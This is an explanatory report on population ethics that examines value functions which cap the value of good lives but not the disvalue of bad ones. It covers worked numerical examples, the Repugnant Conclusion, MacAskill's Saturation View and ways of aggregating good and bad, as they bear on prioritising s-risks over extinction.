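# Value Functions That Limit the Good but Not the Bad, and the Priority of Averting Very Bad Futures

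## What does it mean to limit the good but not the bad?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares futures that differ in how many people live and how well. A recurring question is whether each extra good life adds the same amount of value. Some people think each adds less than the one before, perhaps with a ceiling on the total, while each extra life of suffering is as bad as the last. In this report, an asymmetric view is any theory with both features.

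Limiting the good but not the bad matters for what humanity should guard against first. People who care about the very long term often treat human extinction as the catastrophe to prevent. But some lasting futures could be worse than extinction because they would contain suffering on a vast scale. The risk of such a future is often called an "s-risk". If the good lost through extinction is limited and the bad in a terrible future is not, then perhaps averting very bad futures should take priority over preventing extinction. Whether that follows depends on the exact form of the view and on the probabilities.

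### Putting numbers on futures

A value function assigns each possible future a number for how good or bad it is overall. In the formal setup of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a future's value depends only on how many individuals live at each level of welfare. A function V represents a moral theory if V(X) is greater than V(Y) exactly when future X is better than future Y according to the theory.

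That condition only fixes the order. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3,000 rank three futures identically, whereas the claim that good lives add "less and less" is about the size of the gaps. One way to measure the gaps is with gambles. In *Better Futures*, an essay series with two parts co-written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) sets extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. Another future scores p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a probability p of the best future and extinction otherwise. In one illustration, a happy civilisation that never leaves the solar system scores 0.8 on a view with a ceiling and 0.0001 on a view without one. The same test works for futures worse than extinction. If extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a 99% chance of the best future and a 1% chance of some hell, the hell scores −99.

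All this assumes that a moral theory can compare any two gambles and that its comparisons obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this is a substantive assumption, since some theories do not rank every pair of futures.

Extinction here means the end of humanity with no morally valuable successor. Giving it the value 0 is a convention, like measuring heights from sea level, and does not mean that nothing of moral importance would happen afterwards. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that animals could go on living and suffering until a brighter sun boils away the seas in one to two billion years. Individual lives have a separate zero, the level above which a life is worth living. "Good lives" are above this level and "bad lives" are below it.

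### Expected value and the case for preventing extinction

Actions can only make possible futures more or less likely, and we usually evaluate them by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An even chance of a future worth 10 or one worth −4 has an expected value of 3.

The simplest theory to use in this formula is the total view, on which the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing in it, with no limit in either direction. Doubling the number of equally good lives doubles their value, however many people already exist. Philosophers have spent decades on the view's awkward consequences, above all the Repugnant Conclusion that, for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. The relevant consequence here is how bad extinction is on the total view.

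The argument belongs to longtermism, the idea that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines strong longtermism as the stronger claim that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the standard calculation in *The case for strong longtermism*. Extinction is permanent, and humanity may last a very long time if it survives. If the average life is clearly good, the loss from extinction is the combined value of all the lives that would have followed.

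Their most cautious estimate is 10^14 future lives, or ten billion lives per century for a million years. Their main estimate is 10^24, because even a tiny probability of settling the galaxy, or of conscious digital minds, raises the average enormously. If a project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, it is worth a million lives on the cautious estimate and ten quadrillion on the main one.

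The result depends heavily on the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives in the near term, while $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids adds 300,000 future lives on their main figure and only 0.00003 on their cautious one. People who expect a vast future still often conclude that the overwhelming priority is to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, for risk-neutral believers in the total view, this should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes the line to argue against it.

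Maximizing expected value with no upper limit on value also leads to fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny probability of an enormous outcome to a near-certainty of a very large one. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept this. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls nearly the same thing recklessness and proves that anyone who maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper bound.

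### Linear, concave, bounded

A value function is linear in good lives if each additional good life adds the same amount of value. It is concave if each adds less than the one before. It is bounded above if the value of a future can never exceed some fixed limit.

A value function can be concave without being bounded, because a curve can keep flattening without having a ceiling. The square root, for example, takes 100 to 10, 10,000 to 100 and a million to 1,000, and it eventually passes any number. Beckstead and Thomas say that value has a ceiling if there is some outcome and some multiple n such that nothing finite is more than n times better than that outcome. Badness would likewise have a floor if there were some terrible outcome and some n such that nothing finite is more than n times worse.

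A limit on value is a claim about how good an outcome is, even when it is certain, whereas risk aversion is a claim about how to choose under uncertainty. Someone who thinks value has no limit could still choose a safe option over a gamble with a higher expected value.

### An example to work with

Here is a small asymmetric view that one can calculate with by hand:

V = 100·G/(G + 100) − B

G and B are the numbers of good and bad lives, in billions. For simplicity, all the good lives are equally good and all the bad ones equally bad.

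A future with 100 billion good lives and no bad ones has a value of 50. With 900 billion good lives the value is 90, and with 9,900 billion it is 99. No number of good lives brings it to 100. Each additional billion bad lives lowers the value by 1, no matter how many there already are.

Near zero, good and bad lives count almost equally. The first billion good lives add 0.99, which nearly cancels a billion bad ones. Someone who accepts this function does not think that suffering as such matters more than happiness, unlike someone who counts every bad life as, say, ten times as important as a good one at every scale. In the example, a good life counts for much less than a bad one only when many good lives already exist. Once there are 100 billion good lives, the next billion adds about 0.25. After 900 billion it adds about 0.01, and after 9,900 billion about 0.0001.

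In that last case the value is 99. More good lives can add less than one point, so no number of them can offset another billion bad lives. They could offset another half a billion, but only with 10,000 billion more good lives. A future with 100 billion bad lives is worse than extinction no matter how many good lives it also contains.

The ceiling also changes how gambles are ranked. On the total view, a coin flip between 9,900 billion good lives and extinction is better than 100 billion good lives for certain, because its expected value is 4,950 rather than 100, counting in billions of lives. On the example function, the coin flip is slightly worse, at 49.5 against 50. On that function, no gamble between a larger population of good lives and extinction is better than the certain 100 billion if its chance of success is one half or less, however large the population.

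The number 100 matters only because it is low. If we replace both 100s in the formula with a trillion, 9,900 billion good lives score within a thousandth of 9,900, their score on the total view. So a ceiling only matters in practice if a future civilisation could get reasonably close to it, a point MacAskill and Moorhouse also make.

### Four shapes

A value function can limit the good, the bad, both or neither. The table gives one formula for each of the four relevant shapes, with the values of futures that contain only good lives or only bad ones. In every formula, the first good life adds as much value as the first bad life subtracts, so the formulas differ only in how they value larger numbers of lives.

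| Shape | Formula | 100 billion good | 900 billion good | 9,900 billion good | 9,900 billion bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited both ways (the total view) | G − B | 100 | 900 | 9,900 | −9,900 |
| Limited both ways | 100·G/(G + 100) − 100·B/(B + 100) | 50 | 90 | 99 | −99 |
| Limited above only | 100·G/(G + 100) − B | 50 | 90 | 99 | −9,900 |
| Concave but unlimited above, linear below | 100·ln(1 + G/100) − B | 69 | 230 | 461 | −9,900 |

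The bottom two rows are asymmetric views. Philosophers have paid most attention to the one with a ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside the version without a ceiling in a footnote, because it has nearly all the problems of a bounded view and is also fanatical. That may be a good reason not to believe it, but it still belongs in the discussion because the table shows the good side falling to less than a twentieth of the bad side even without a ceiling.

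Few of these writers favor limiting both the good and the bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse find any meaningful limit on badness implausible, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of bad life become any less bad.

All four formulas total the good and the bad lives separately before combining them. This is a choice, since the bounded theory in *Beyond Existential Risk* instead adds everyone's wellbeing into one net sum and then applies a function with an upper bound to that sum.

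### Views that look similar

Negative utilitarians also give more weight to suffering, but much more radically. Mogensen describes their view as holding that one outcome is worse than another if it contains a greater sum of ill-being, and happiness cannot make up the difference. The example function assigns a value of 49, far above extinction, to a future with 100 billion good lives and one billion bad ones. A negative utilitarian counts only the suffering in that future, including any pain in the good lives, since ill-being inside a happy life counts as much as any other. The best-known objection, from R. N. Smart, is that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that could kill everyone painlessly. Mogensen notes that, strictly, the argument works only if the animals die too.

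Lexical views rank futures the way a dictionary orders words. Each future gets two numbers, and the second matters only when the first is tied. If the first number measures extreme suffering and the second measures everything else, no amount of good can outweigh any of that suffering. (A lexical view can also favour the good. Mogensen describes a version with something like John Stuart Mill's "higher pleasures" in first place, on which a life that has them outweighs any number of lives only barely not worth living.) Like a suffering-first lexical view, the example function implies that no number of good lives outweighs 100 billion bad ones. But the two can treat risks differently. On the example function, a one-in-a-million risk of 100 billion bad lives lowers expected value by 0.0001, and a few hundred thousand good lives would make up for that in a future that otherwise had none. On a suffering-first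 view that applies expected value to the first number, no amount of good could make up for even that risk.

On another view, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one is neutral, making the world neither better nor worse. This is not an asymmetric view with the ceiling at zero, though it sounds like one. Mogensen, following John Broome, explains why with an example. Suppose Afryea exists with a welfare of 5, and one could add a second person, Beom-seok, at level 5 or at level 6. If "neutral" means "exactly as good", then both additions leave the world exactly as good as it was, so they are exactly as good as each other. But they cannot be, because Beom-seok is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off.

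Defenders of neutrality therefore do better to say that the larger world is neither better, worse nor equally good. Single numbers can't represent that relation, so their view has no value function of the kind in the table. Neutrality also implies that the billions of happy people who would never be born are no reason to regret human extinction, whereas on the example function their absence can lower a world's value by almost 100.

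## Why think that goodness runs out and badness does not?

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Philosophers first proposed that extra good lives add less and less value because they wanted to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the idea that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any given number of excellent ones. Derek Parfit's original 1984 version is about populations of at least ten billion excellent lives.

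The total view implies this because it ranks populations by their total wellbeing. Suppose an excellent life scores 100 and a life barely worth living scores 0.1. Ten billion excellent lives then contain 1,000 billion units of wellbeing, and eleven trillion lives barely worth living contain 1,100 billion, so the total view ranks the second population higher. Making the first population larger or happier only raises the number of lives barely worth living needed to outrank it.

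Some people accept the Repugnant Conclusion and say it seems repugnant only because nobody can imagine such large numbers. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, disagrees. He says we don't need to picture any particular number to understand the belief that no number of barely good lives would be enough.

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from the idea that population growth is worth more when there are few people than when there are many. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, explains that Hurka drew an analogy with endangered species. We go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species just because so few remain, and perhaps people are similar. Hurka's theory has a separate curve for each average level of wellbeing, and each curve flattens as the population grows. To find a world's value, one takes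 the curve for its average wellbeing and reads off the height at its population size.

In 1989, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng explored a similar theory, which multiplies average wellbeing by a size factor that rises with population towards a limit. If ten billion people take the size factor halfway to its limit, ten billion excellent lives are worth 500 times as much as any number of barely good lives, so the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

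A ceiling lets a theory escape the Repugnant Conclusion only if it is lower for barely good lives than for excellent ones. The bounded theory in *Beyond Existential Risk*, for instance, applies its curve to total wellbeing, however that wellbeing is spread across lives. With the curve from the example function, and wellbeing in billions of units, the ten billion excellent lives score 90.9 and the eleven trillion barely good ones score 91.7. The ceiling narrows the gap, but the barely good lives still rank higher.

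Theories that do escape have other problems. On Hurka's theory, adding a person with a life worth living can make the world worse by lowering the average. Hurka found this acceptable. Sider reports an objection from James Hudson, who imagined creating a hermit who has a good life and never affects anyone. If averages matter, whether creating the hermit is good could depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

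Sider constructed a theory that avoids this objection. It ranks everyone with a good life from best off to worst off, counts the first person's wellbeing in full, divides the second person's by a number r slightly above 1, the third person's by r², and so on. Adding a good life now always helps, and the total for any one level of wellbeing still has a ceiling. But the wellbeing of worse-off people counts for less, which favors inequality. If r is 1.001, a world with one person at 19.995 and another at 0 is better than a world with two people at 10. Sider did not endorse the theory and only wanted to show that Hudson had not refuted every theory of this kind.

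Spears and Stefánsson (2021) raise a more general doubt in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*. They assume that adding someone with an excellent life by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, would not make any realistic population worse. They also assume that humanity has a long future in which people are better off on average than people have been so far. They show that, given these assumptions, theories like Hurka's and Ng's imply countless particular cases of the Repugnant Conclusion, though not the fully general version.

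Ng's formula shows how this happens. Suppose people in the future are on average ten times as well off as the professor. Adding the professor to a population of n people lowers average wellbeing by a fraction of about 0.9/n. For the world not to get worse, the size factor has to grow by at least that fraction, and so almost in proportion to the population. If this holds over a thousandfold increase in population, the size factor grows about 500-fold. A population a thousand times as large can then be better even if its members are only a little more than one five-hundredth as well off. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that wanting to avoid repugnant conclusions is not a good reason to adopt such a theory.

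Parfit wanted to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without limiting the good. On his view, each extra barely good life adds as much value as the last, yet enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. Ordinary numbers cannot represent this, since a sum that grows without limit eventually passes any fixed number. Parfit responds that the value of very different things is imprecise. A fairly successful writer's life might be no worse than a doctor's, and the doctor's no worse than a slightly more successful writer's, although the first writer's life is clearly worse than the second's. Similarly, a long series of populations, each larger and slightly less happy than the one before, could end in a much worse world even though no single step is an improvement or a clear loss.

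Accepting Parfit's solution means giving up value functions, and with them the usual way of calculating expected value. But the solution weakens the argument from the Repugnant Conclusion to a ceiling on goodness, since one can reject that conclusion and still think that additional good lives never add less value than earlier ones.

### Keeping a good future instead of gambling it

A second argument for limiting the good starts from a future of very happy lives rather than barely good ones. In this future, a large population lives in freedom and peace on a restored Earth. These people never leave the solar system, and their society ends with the Sun in about five billion years. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls a future like this a "common-sense utopia" and discusses whether we should give it up for a gamble.

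A civilisation that spread through space might reach 10^22 stars. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, a gamble with a slightly better than 1 in 10^22 chance of that civilisation, and extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Less extreme gambles also seem wrong to many people. For example, a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction has twice the expected number of good lives.

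If we should refuse the 10% gamble, and expected value is the right guide, then the larger utopia must be less than ten times as good as the common-sense utopia. This implies that each additional good life adds less value, but not that total value has a ceiling. On a square-root curve, for example, a utopia 20 times as large is about 4.5 times as good. To get a ceiling, we have to judge that the 10% gamble would be wrong however large the prize, which would mean that nothing is more than ten times as good as the common-sense utopia.

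These judgements have other possible explanations. Extinction would usually kill everyone now alive, and people may refuse the gamble for their sake. The essay rules this out by placing the extinction a few hundred years in the future. Ordinary risk aversion is harder to rule out. A risk-averse person could refuse the gamble while still thinking that the larger utopia is 20 times as good.

MacAskill also discusses an argument for accepting such gambles in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from his joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If we are certain to get a very good outcome, it seems better to trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing and a 0.1% chance of nothing. We can then make the same trade again, multiplying the wellbeing by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10^22.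 Each trade looks about as good as the one before, so stopping at any point seems arbitrary.

If value has a ceiling, then near that ceiling ten times as much wellbeing adds almost no value. Why would the value of wellbeing level off like that?

### The value of variety

MacAskill argues that a very large future would eventually run out of new kinds of good things. He compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people have very good lives and differ widely in their personalities, interests and achievements. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Homogeneity contains slightly more wellbeing, but MacAskill finds it impoverished and thinks Variety is better.

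He argues partly from choices within a single life. He thinks most people offered an extremely long life would prefer many different wonderful experiences to one perfect moment repeated forever, even if they could never get bored. He also argues from art and exploration. A replica of Michelangelo's *David* has some value, but less than the original had when Michelangelo made it, and reaching the South Pole for the thousandth time is less of an achievement than reaching it first.

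The Saturation View turns this into a value function. It arranges all possible kinds of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds light at its own place and nearby, in proportion to how good it is. Brightness increases with light at a diminishing rate, up to a maximum, so further experiences of the same kind add less and less. The goodness of a world is the map's total brightness. Bad experiences have a separate map, and the default version of the view subtracts its total brightness from that of the good map.

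Forethought's draft illustrates this with a map of nine cells in a three-by-three grid. A cell that receives x units of light has a brightness of x/(x + 1), so one unit gives 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives 1. This is the curve from the example function in different units. An experience lights only its own cell and the cells that touch it, at most six cells in total in this example. A world of copies can therefore never score more than 6, however many there are, while a varied world can approach 9.

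The full theory has a far larger map, possibly with trillions of trillions of distinguishable places, and its curves stay almost straight until a place is very crowded. MacAskill stresses in his reply to comments on *The Saturation View* that a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first. An extra copy adds little only when there are already an enormous number of them. The view therefore gives nearly the same results as the total view for small or varied populations.

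That makes the theory more plausible but also sets its ceiling very high. MacAskill thinks even a joyful and diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were broadly human and none were like those of aliens or AIs. Someone who accepts the Saturation View might therefore agree that goodness has a limit and still think nearly every future we could reach is far below it.

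The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. If everyone in Variety were raised to the wellbeing of the best-off person, while their lives otherwise stayed as different as before, that would surely be an improvement. The improved world would have exactly the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity. If only levels of wellbeing matter, the improved world and Homogeneity are equally good, so Homogeneity must be better than the original Variety.

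MacAskill replies that variety is a feature of the whole pattern and need not benefit any particular person. He also returns to the case of a single life, where choosing varied experiences over your best moment repeated forever makes some moments worse than they could have been but may make your life as a whole better. People who think the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance should be willing to say the same about the world and the lives in it. Others may reasonably answer that a person can be compensated at one time for a loss at another, whereas one person's worse life does nothing for someone else.

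The view can also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but only if we add the assumption that barely good experiences can cover just a limited part of the map of possible experiences. MacAskill gives some independent reasons to believe this. For example, a bike ride can be barely enjoyable, while a flash of creative insight cannot. He also says we may adopt the assumption because it leads to plausible verdicts, including the rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion. To the extent that the assumption rests on those verdicts, the theory does not explain why the conclusion is wrong. And because MacAskill prefers to count experiences instead of whole lives, his version still implies that enough "rollercoaster" lives, whose great joys and miseries almost cancel out, could be better than a population of excellent lives, though he does not find this repugnant.

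### Does suffering ever matter less because there is more of it?

Parfit thought that no such limit could apply to lives full of suffering. He wrote, "The badness of more such suffering would never decline." The function in the table that is limited both ways illustrates the view he rejected. It gives 900 billion bad lives a value of −90, and another 100 billion lower the total to −90.9, so those 100 billion count for slightly less than the first billion did.

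Sider's theory has the same problem, because it discounts bad lives in the same way as good ones. If r is 1.001 and 10,000 people already suffer equally badly, one more victim would count for about 1/22,000 as much as the first. It is hard to see what could justify this, since the new victim suffers just as much as the first and gets no relief from the others' suffering.

People who favor an asymmetric view can agree with Parfit up to this point, but he was arguing against them. He took the constant badness of suffering to be a strong objection to any theory on which good lives add less and less. He argued that we cannot plausibly say that additional bad lives matter less and less, and that we cannot plausibly restrict diminishing value to good lives either. If both claims are right, theories of diminishing value fail.

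Parfit gives no argument for the second step. He grants in the same sentence that suffering and happiness are asymmetrical in some ways, then moves on to his own view. Perhaps he thought that any reason for discounting the billionth good life would also be a reason for discounting the billionth bad one. The person living the billionth good life enjoys it just as much as the first person did, so we need a reason why their happiness should count for less if the suffering of one more victim always counts in full.

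One possible answer is that bad lives have victims, while nobody misses out if a happy person never exists. *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (Mathison 2018) discusses a well-known version from David Benatar, who thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. But this idea leads to something closer to the view that adding happy people is neutral, not to a limit that good lives gradually approach. If an unlived happy life is no loss because nobody is deprived, that is as true of the first happy life as of the trillionth.

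Another reply is that goods and evils need not mirror each other, a subject Hurka examines in *Asymmetries in Value* (2010). His survey *Value Theory* (2014) describes a moderate view on which a pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good, so that preventing the pain is more important, though not infinitely more. This counts against any general presumption of symmetry, but it does not show that pleasures add less and less value as their number grows, because a pain could count for twice as much as a pleasure at every scale.

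Mathison, whose thesis Hurka supervised, discusses differences in the shape of the curves relating the intensity of pleasure and pain to their value, which are closer to what an asymmetric view requires. He endorses Jamie Mayerfeld's argument that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. Mayerfeld thinks twelve hours of extreme torture would be worse than a lifetime of bleak, low-level misery. Mathison finds nothing similar for pleasure, since twelve hours of euphoria do not seem better than a lifetime of mild enjoyment. G. E. Moore went further and held that each equal increase in a pleasure's intensity adds less value than the one before.

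Philosophers have defended a flattening curve for pleasure and a steepening one for pain, and Parfit's second step is not obviously true. But these curves describe how intense an experience is, usually within one life. An asymmetric view is about the number of lives, and adding a billion people in moderate pain does not make anyone's pain more intense. Supporters of such a view still need a reason why the number of lives should matter less only when the lives are good. Variety might be one, if it matters for good experiences but not for bad ones.

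### Three ways to treat the bad

The Saturation View leaves open whether badness has a limit. Forethought's draft lists three options. Bad experiences could add up without limit, as on the total view, while only good ones saturate. Both could saturate, with the worst possible world as bad as the best possible world is good. Or both could saturate, with the worst possible world further below zero than the best is above it. The first option is an asymmetric view in the sense used here. MacAskill uses the second as his default but finds it natural to think that the third is right.

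MacAskill's first argument against leaving the bad unlimited compares another pair of worlds. In Diverse Hell, an enormous number of people each suffer a distinctive form of torture, and some suffer slightly more than others. Uniform Hell has the same number of people, all perfect copies of the person who suffers most in Diverse Hell. If suffering adds up, Uniform Hell is worse because it contains more suffering. MacAskill's intuition is that Diverse Hell is worse. If so, variety matters for bad experiences too, and the same diminishing returns should perhaps apply to them.

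MacAskill admits that the intuition about bad lives is less clear than the one about good lives. Dante's hell is full of different torments, but that is partly because each punishment has to fit a sin, and the horror of Sisyphus's punishment lies in its repetition. In his reply to comments, MacAskill calls his intuitions mixed and suggests a version of the theory with many kinds of good experience but only one kind of bad, so that a variety of tortures is no worse than the same amount of uniform torture.

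People who are sure that Diverse Hell is worse do not have to accept a limit on badness. They could say that all suffering counts in full and that a variety of torments makes things even worse. The Saturation View instead explains the judgement by giving the suffering of copies less weight once there are very many of them, which Parfit found indefensible. Supposing that there is only one kind of bad experience does not avoid this objection, because if the same curve applies to that kind, its badness still levels off.

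If choices within a single life are evidence about the value of variety across lives, as MacAskill thinks, they also support a limit on goodness more than a limit on badness. Someone who would get less out of the thousandth repetition of a perfect evening would not regard the thousandth repetition of the same torture as minor, even if it hurt only as much as the first.

MacAskill also objects that unlimited badness leads to fanaticism about tiny risks of enormous suffering and brings back a negative version of the Repugnant Conclusion. He concedes, however, that if badness were limited, additional suffering would count for too little in worlds that already contain a great deal of it.

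His third option shows that a view can limit badness and still have many of the same implications. Suppose we keep the ceiling of 100 from the example function and give badness a floor of −1,000, so that B billion bad lives subtract 1000·B/(B + 1000). The first bad lives still count as much as the first good ones. The floor only raises the number of bad lives that no number of good lives can offset, from 100 billion to about 111 billion. So someone who accepts the ceiling but is unsure whether badness is unlimited would still think that enough suffering cannot be outweighed.

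### What surveys of ordinary intuitions measure

Since so much of this rests on intuition, it would help to know how widely people share the relevant judgements. But a question about whether suffering matters more than happiness could be about an exchange rate, such as ten good lives for every bad life, or about a ceiling on the value of good lives, which makes the rate depend on how many good lives there already are. The table shows how many good lives it takes to bring the value of a world with a given number of bad lives back up to zero, under a fixed rate of ten to one and under the example function.

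| Bad lives (billions) | Good lives needed at ten to one (billions) | Good lives needed on the example function (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 500 | 100 |
| 90 | 900 | 900 |
| 99 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 100 | 1,000 | no number is enough |

Someone with a fixed exchange rate can care much more about suffering in small populations, and much less in large ones, than someone who accepts the example function. At 90 billion bad lives, the two give the same answer. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two views with a survey about only one population size.

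Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked participants what mix of happy and unhappy people would make a population good overall. Participants wanted more happy people than unhappy ones, which is evidence of an exchange rate above one to one. The result would support a ceiling on goodness only if the required ratio kept rising as the population grew.

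An older survey that Mathison cites, by Erik Nord and colleagues (1999), compared treatments for a very severe disability and a mild one. When people imagined facing an equal risk of either condition themselves, they were generally indifferent between the treatments. When the conditions affected different people, they preferred treating one person with the severe condition to treating a few hundred with the mild one. This shows how much priority people give to those who are worse off, but it doesn't involve an exchange rate between happiness and suffering or a ceiling on happiness.

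Thought experiments about pain and pleasure have a similar limitation. Mayerfeld imagines a drug that produces pleasure as intense as the pain that anesthesia prevents, and expects people to agree that anesthesia is the more important invention. Mathison points out that people may be imagining pains more intense than any pleasure they can imagine. If so, the example does not even show how they weigh pain against equally intense pleasure. To find out whether people think goodness has a limit, a study would have to hold the quality of the lives fixed, ask how many good lives could make up for a given number of bad ones, and then repeat the question for much larger populations.

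## How do such views combine good lives with bad ones?

The number of good lives needed to make up for a bad one depends partly on the order of the arithmetic. The example function applies its flattening curve to the good lives and then subtracts the bad ones. We could instead subtract first and apply the curve to the result. The two procedures agree about any future that contains only good lives or only bad ones, but they can disagree completely about a future that contains both.

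### Subtracting afterwards or beforehand

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe both procedures in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays. They start with a curve v that passes through zero, bends towards a ceiling for positive amounts, and may or may not have a floor for negative ones. Separate aggregation means adding up all the goods and transforming that total with v, doing the same for the bads, and then adding the two results:

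value = v(g) + v(−b)

Joint aggregation means subtracting the bads from the goods and transforming only the net amount:

value = v(g − b)

In the running example, v(x) is 100·x/(x + 100) when x is positive and x when x is negative. Separate aggregation then gives the example function. Joint aggregation gives 100·(G − B)/(G − B + 100) if there are more good lives than bad ones, and G − B if there are fewer.

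At small scales, separate and joint aggregation give similar results because the example curve is still almost straight. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's case of 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, if each unit is a billion lives, the curve gives 8.1 with separate aggregation and 8.3 with joint aggregation.

Now consider two larger worlds. World 1 has 9,900 billion good lives and 100 billion bad ones. World 2 has 100 billion good lives and no bad ones. With separate aggregation, World 1 scores 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than extinction, and World 2 scores 50. With joint aggregation, World 1 has a net 9,800 billion good lives and scores about 99, while World 2 still scores 50, so World 1 now ranks higher. The two worlds would be equally good on the separate view if World 1 had 49 billion bad lives, and on the joint view if it had 9,800 billion, almost as many as its good lives.

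Joint aggregation lets each bad life cancel a good one, and in World 1 the cancelled good lives were adding almost nothing. The 100 billion bad lives therefore lower its value by only 0.01, whereas a world containing only those lives would have a value of −100. The victims suffer just as much in both cases, but in World 1 their suffering counts about ten thousand times less because so many other people are happy.

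So a joint view with a ceiling is fully asymmetric only where bad lives outnumber good ones. Anywhere else, a further bad life does not count in full. Parfit thought it indefensible to discount someone's suffering because many others also suffer. It seems no easier to justify the discount to that person on the grounds that many others are happy.

Joint aggregation ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the total view, because the curve always rises and a larger net total therefore always gets a higher value. The ceiling only affects choices between gambles. This may appeal to someone who accepts the total view's rankings and only wants to avoid risking a good future for a small chance of a much better one. But they also have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and to agree that enough good lives can outweigh any amount of suffering.

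### One star system in 10^22

MacAskill and Moorhouse find separate aggregation more natural, but they show that it makes very small proportions of suffering matter enormously. Their first example is a symmetric view, with a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. They assume that the common-sense utopia, which occupies a single star system, gets at least halfway to the ceiling. They then imagine a civilisation that has spread to all 10^22 stars humanity could ever affect and uses one part in 10^22 of its resources for bad things and the rest for good.

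One part in 10^22 is a whole star system's worth of bads. By symmetry, that much badness gets at least halfway to the floor. The good side can't pass the ceiling, so this future achieves less than half of the possible value. (The same fraction of today's global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.)

We can check this with the curve from the example. Suppose S good star systems and T bad ones have a total value of 100·S/(S + 1) − 100·T/(T + 1). One good system alone has a value of 50. Nearly 10^22 good systems and one bad one have a value very slightly below 100 − 50 = 50. If a single utopia took us 80% of the way to the ceiling, as in another illustration, one bad system would subtract 80 and leave a total of at most 20.

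The common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people alive at any time, so its bad counterpart would have something like as many people living in misery at any time, for as long as their star lasts. It doesn't seem strange to regard that as a terrible flaw in any civilisation, even though the fraction makes the result sound absurd. It is harder to accept that the other 10^22 good star systems do so little to make up for it, when one of them alone would have been worth half the maximum possible value.

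An asymmetric view is stricter still. If badness has no floor and bads initially count as much as goods, each bad star system subtracts 100. A civilisation is then no better than extinction if one part in 10^22 of it is bad, and half that amount removes half its value. The difference between the symmetric and asymmetric views grows with the amount of suffering. If half of all the stars were hells, the future's value on the symmetric view would be about 0, because the good side would be at its ceiling and the bad side at its floor. Without the floor, its value would be about −5 × 10^23.

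We could raise the upper limit on the good until one bad star system no longer mattered. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the view would then no longer explain why we should refuse to gamble the common-sense utopia.

A floor creates its own problems, which differ between the two methods. Suppose badness is limited to −100 and a world contains only bad lives, 9,900 billion of them, giving it a value of −99. With separate aggregation, we could improve this world by adding two billion good lives and any number of further bad ones, since the good lives add almost 2 and the bad ones can subtract at most 1. With joint aggregation, that trade would make things worse, but a coin flip could greatly improve the expected value. Heads adds 9,900 billion good lives and raises the value to 0, while tails adds any number of bad lives and lowers it to no less than −100. The expected value is about −50,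 compared with −99 without the flip. Given such results, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that separate aggregation without a floor is perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view.

### Scale tipping

Their main objection to joint aggregation applies even without a floor. In a world with a million billion good lives and a million billion bad ones, the two groups cancel on the joint view, so the world is exactly as good as extinction. Adding another 100 billion good lives, one for every 20,000 people already there, raises the value to 50. Half the people in this vast world have lives of suffering, yet it is now as good as World 2, which has 100 billion happy people and no suffering.

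MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "scale tipping". In their version, a million galaxies of bads exactly balance some number of galaxies of goods, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole future great. They find it strange that such a small change could take a future from equal in value to extinction to nearly as good as possible.

The total view shares part of this problem, because it also ranks the world with a million billion miserable lives and a slightly larger number of happy ones level with World 2. Both worlds have a net 100 billion good lives. But on the total view, 100 is a very small score for a world of that size, which could have scored two million if everyone had been happy. On the view with a ceiling, the same world has half of all the value there could ever be, even though its happiness and misery almost balance.

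With separate aggregation, the extra 100 billion good lives make almost no difference. The world scores about −999,900 with or without them, because the good side was already at 99.99.

### Multiplying the average by the numbers

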